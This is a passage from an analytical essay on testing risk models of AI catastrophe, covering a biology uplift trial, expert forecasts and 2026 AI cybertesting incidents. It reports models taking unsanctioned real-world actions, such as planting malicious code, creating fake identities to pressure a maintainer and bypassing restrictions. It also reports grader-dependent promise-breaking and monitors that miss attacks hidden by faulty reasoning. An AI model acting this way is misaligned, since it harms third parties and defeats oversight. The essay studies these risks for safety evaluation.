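Experiments can test the capability link directly. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned about half to use the leading AI models and the internet, and the rest to use the internet alone. The participants spent eight weeks in the summer of 2025 attempting five tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received only safety and AI training, and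 had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The assessors did not know which group each sample came from.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent) completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, but its 95 per cent range is wide, from 0.24 to 2.62, because so few people succeeded. The researchers calculated that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling. Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, expresses "some confidence" in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, that there was no large effect, which is about as much confidence as these figures support.

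Records of partial progress were more informative. More of the AI group than of the comparison group reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. In an analysis devised after the trial, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4 (range 0.74 to 2.62).

This trial is especially useful for testing a model because people had predicted its result. Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median forecasts were 12 per cent success without AI and 27 per cent with it. If the 27 per cent forecast had been right, the chance of four or fewer successes among the 77 participants who had AI would have been about one in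 a million. The trial therefore refuted the forecast of how many people would succeed with AI, but not the forecast of how much AI would help, because the two medians imply a ratio of 2.25, which is within the trial's range.

The same people estimated the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. The median was 0.3 per cent, and the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005 to 1 per cent, a 200-fold range. After they learned the trial's results, the median fell to 0.2 per cent, and 30 of the 65 people who answered again left their estimate unchanged. A large surprise about one link had lowered the median estimate for the whole chain by about a third. The second set of estimates was also closer together, but the respondents had seen each other's forecasts before answering again, so some may have moved towards the group.

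The result is a poor guide to later systems. Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as a worst case, since newer specialised tools make fewer of the errors in DNA sequences that held participants back. The researchers also supplied the equipment and materials, so the trial did not test the access link.

The design does carry over. Parry and colleagues asked for forecasts of a repeat with newer AI, and the median forecast of the success rate with AI was 7 per cent for 2026 and 11 per cent for 2030. These are dated predictions that could turn out to be wrong. With 77 people in the AI group, a true rate of 7 per cent would produce ten or more successes only 4 per cent of the time. The organisers could therefore announce beforehand that ten or more successes would count against the 2026 forecast.

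The pooled estimate is uncertain by a factor of about 1.9 in either direction, which also indicates how precisely such a trial can measure a link. If researchers measured three of the five links that precisely, with independent errors, the whole chain would be uncertain by a factor of nearly seven. Measuring those three links perfectly would reduce that to a factor of five.

### Harmful actions in tests

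For loss of control, tests of AI behaviour provide evidence about the attempt link. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven AI models. The models had to find protected data on a simulated network, with access to the real internet and without the usual filters against misuse. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, models took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of the runs. In the worst case, a model tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to press a maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused.

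Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the company's own model, Claude Mythos 5, accounted for nine of the ten, in 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other, in 35 runs, and the remaining five models had none in 44. Nine out of 43 is 21 per cent, which is compatible with a true rate of about 11 to 35 per cent. This range is too narrow because the runs were not independent. One model left public messages and accounts that models in other runs found and used.

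The rate depends greatly on what counts as an opportunity. In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four other incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described the tests as simulations without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of tests in which it believed a model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents comprising six runs, or one run in 23,500. After finding a fourth incident, it searched 481 million records of many kinds and found no others as severe. The total was seven runs, or one in 69 million records.

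A modeller could take any figure from one in five to one in 69 million as the probability of an attempt. The counts differ partly because the two organisations looked for different degrees of harm, but mostly because the large collections consist overwhelmingly of tasks that gave the AI little reason or opportunity to attack anyone. To test the attempt link against a count, the modeller first has to specify the kind of task, the AI's access and its instructions. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder cases, such as submitting a sensitive form on a real website or working around a restriction to reach data behind a fee. To turn these into a rate, an analyst would likewise need to know how many similar tasks involved no such behaviour.

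Researchers can rerun an AI incident from any point with one fact changed, which they can't do with a shipwreck. When Anthropic gave Mythos 5 clearer evidence that its surroundings were real, the model still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous. Another model had stopped its attack when it discovered that the target was real, but it continued in most of the reruns, so the original outcome may have been luck. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 per cent of the time.

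It is unclear how well these rates carry over to real systems. Anthropic is cautious because the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) still gives a reason to take such results seriously. In its simulations, Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it stated that an attack would harm real people, and models from other companies showed similar results.

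Anthropic concedes that its tests before release gave no warning of misbehaviour as severe as in these incidents, and AISI had not anticipated it either. The incidents did not test any stated probability. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk of unauthorised actions that contribute substantially to a catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". The 2026 incidents can neither confirm nor refute this estimate, because it gave no number, covered Anthropic's models in use in the summer of 2025, and concerned catastrophes, not the smaller events that might come before one.

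### Behaviour that depends on the grader

More test runs would not help if AI models behave well only when they expect someone to score them. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, examined this possibility in models trained by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores a model's outputs and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run without safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents saying that the grader rewards finishing the task, and the other on invented documents saying that it rewards honesty.

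Each copy then received a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The late version broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing, and 9 per cent when they described one that rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points between the two versions.

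Intervening on an AI model's belief about its grader supports a causal arrow from that belief to the model's behaviour, which a count of incidents could not do. Højmark and colleagues also tried their method on models they had trained to pursue known targets. Validation studies of industrial Bayesian networks almost never check their own test in this way.

The percentages do not apply directly to released models, which have had safety training, and the trend varied between tasks. The researchers expect the tendency to grow in future models, but testing that would require a predicted rate and date. The main consequence for a modeller is that a low rate of harmful behaviour in tests may underestimate the rate when nobody is grading, no matter how many runs it is based on.

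Anthropic's investigation also provides evidence about the safeguards link. Its new monitors that watch a model live and can block its actions caught the behaviour reliably. A different monitor, which reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's faulty reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. That reasoning had also contributed to the attack.

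Multiplying average rates understates the risk when two links share a cause like this, as with the attacks on weak and strong firms in the previous section. Suppose an AI attempts something harmful in 2 per cent of tasks, and a monitor misses 5 per cent of staged attempts. Multiplying these rates gives one missed attempt per 1,000 tasks. But if 80 per cent of real attempts come with persuasive reasoning, and the monitor misses half of those and 5 per cent of the rest, it will miss 41 per cent of all attempts, or about one per 120 tasks.

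### The record of AI forecasts

Modellers rely on expert judgement when they cannot run experiments, and the accuracy of past forecasts gives some indication of how good that judgement is. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Most forecasts were lower, but AI reached 94 per cent by September 2026. In a survey from December 2024, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics in about 2054. By October 2026, according to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

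According to Todd, superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, AI researchers underestimated it somewhat less, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that an earlier set of forecasts about 2025 was more accurate. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 per cent, and the outcome was 40.7 per cent. The exception was Cybench, where AI scored 20 percentage points above the median forecast. Cybench is one of the two sets of test tasks used in the ransomware model in the previous section.

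Forecasters of the biology trial erred in the other direction, expecting AI to help novices more than it did. Superforecasters came closest and virologists did worst. Most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment and economic output so far, although they underestimated AI companies' revenue. People may underestimate what AI can do in a test and overestimate how quickly this changes what happens outside one. The evidence for this is thin, but it is enough to show that a modeller should not adjust every expert estimate in the same direction, or assume that whoever did best on one link will do best on the next.

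These records mainly concern capability, and none of the settled questions resembles the escalation link. One unexpected acceleration in AI research would make most of the events Todd asks about happen early, so a dozen misses may amount to only two or three independent ones.

AI systems may soon supply many of the forecasts. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reports that they now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. He considers it an open question whether they do as well on conditional ones, such as how a particular result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. A conditional probability table consists entirely of conditional forecasts. Such forecasts also take longer to score, because a forecast of what monitors will do if an AI attacks can be scored only after an AI attacks. Staged attacks can be used instead, but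 they are somewhat less realistic.

### Evidence for three uses of a model

Using a model only to list possible causes of a catastrophe requires less evidence than using it to compare safeguards, and using it to estimate an absolute probability requires the most. The table gives a proposed standard of evidence for each use, with each row adding to the requirements in the row above. The numerical thresholds are suggestions, and their exact values matter less than setting them before seeing the results.

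| Use | Evidence that would justify it | Result that should end this use |
|---|---|---|
| List causes | Several teams draw up lists separately, and another group checks them against later incidents | More than one in ten serious incidents has a cause that is on no list |
| Compare safeguards | People who did not build the model run trials with and without each safeguard, on newer AI than the builders used | The safeguard that the model ranks first does worse than one it ranks low |
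| State an absolute probability | Several teams estimate the same risk, most links have measured rates, and dated forecasts of intermediate events have proved accurate | The teams differ by more than a factor of ten, or the forecast events happen much more or less often than predicted |

Comparing lists of causes that teams have made separately helps to estimate how many causes all the teams missed. If one team lists 20 causes, another lists 25 and ten appear on both, the teams have found 35 causes between them. The capture–recapture method, which has been used for unreported shipping accidents, gives an estimated total of 50. The true total is probably higher, because both teams will tend to think of the obvious causes. Anthropic's experience shows how a cause can be missed. Before the incidents, it had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no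 permitted solution.

Trials of safeguards can be quick when effects are large. If a safeguard lowers the rate of harmful action from 80 to 30 per cent, testers need only about a dozen runs with it and a dozen without it to detect the difference. If it lowers the rate from 2 to 1 per cent, they need about 2,300 of each for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. That many runs would still be feasible for software, but not for oil platforms.

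Independent testers matter because builders can misread their own results. In July 2026 Anthropic described its first three incidents as closer to operational failures, partly because the models' written reasoning referred to a simulation. By September it had concluded that the reasoning was biased and the behaviour misaligned. It has since given METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI, wide access for an independent investigation.

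To test an absolute probability, the forecasts should cover events that would occur well before a catastrophe. A team might forecast, for example, that a repeat of the novice trial will find at least 20 per cent success with AI by the end of 2027, or that a company will report by then that a model disabled a monitor in ordinary use. Suppose the team makes 20 independent forecasts like these and gives each a probability of 10 per cent. Five or more will come true only 4 per cent of the time if the team is well calibrated, but 76 per cent of the time if the real probabilities are three times as high, so the test has a good chance of exposing a threefold underestimate. It is much worse at exposing an overestimate, because even a well-calibrated team has a 12 per cent chance that none of the 20 events happens. If some of the forecasts depend on the same advance in AI, they are not independent,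 and the 20 would have to count as fewer.

A team could pass all these tests and still know little about escalation. Past epidemics and large computer failures offer some guidance, but modelers who rely on them should report how much the model's total changes when the escalation probability varies over its whole plausible range.

### Results that go out of date

AI changes so fast that a model of AI catastrophe could pass these tests and be obsolete before anyone used it. For example, AISI reports that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier AI models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced. Similarly, the rate fell from 80 per cent for Mythos 5 to 30 per cent for the newer Claude models. Applying the older rate to the newer models would have overestimated theirs by a factor of 2.7, nearly the threefold uncertainty assumed for one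 link.

Because results go out of date as AI changes, it makes sense to give every measurement an expiry date and list the AI models it covers. A team could also forecast how quickly results age by predicting each new AI's rate on an unchanged test before the AI comes out. If the predictions for several generations in a row fall within a factor of two, the team has some reason to trust the next one. If not, it can use the errors to decide how much wider its range should be. A new generation arrives every few months, so the team can check its predictions often, whereas a shipping researcher may wait decades for a comparable change in the fleet.

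Companies and governments also have to make decisions before any of this evidence exists. AISI was right to stop its tests within an hour of its security alert without calculating a probability. As with replacing the pump's seals, the best choice is often the same across a wide range of probabilities. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and a safeguard would halve the risk for a year. With the five-link chain and independent errors, the safeguard is worth between about $14 million and $1.9 billion. It is therefore worth buying for $5 million but not for $10 billion, whichever value in that range is correct. For costs within the range, the decision depends on numbers that nobody has validated. Pinning down three of the links would narrow the range to between about $34 million and $760 million.
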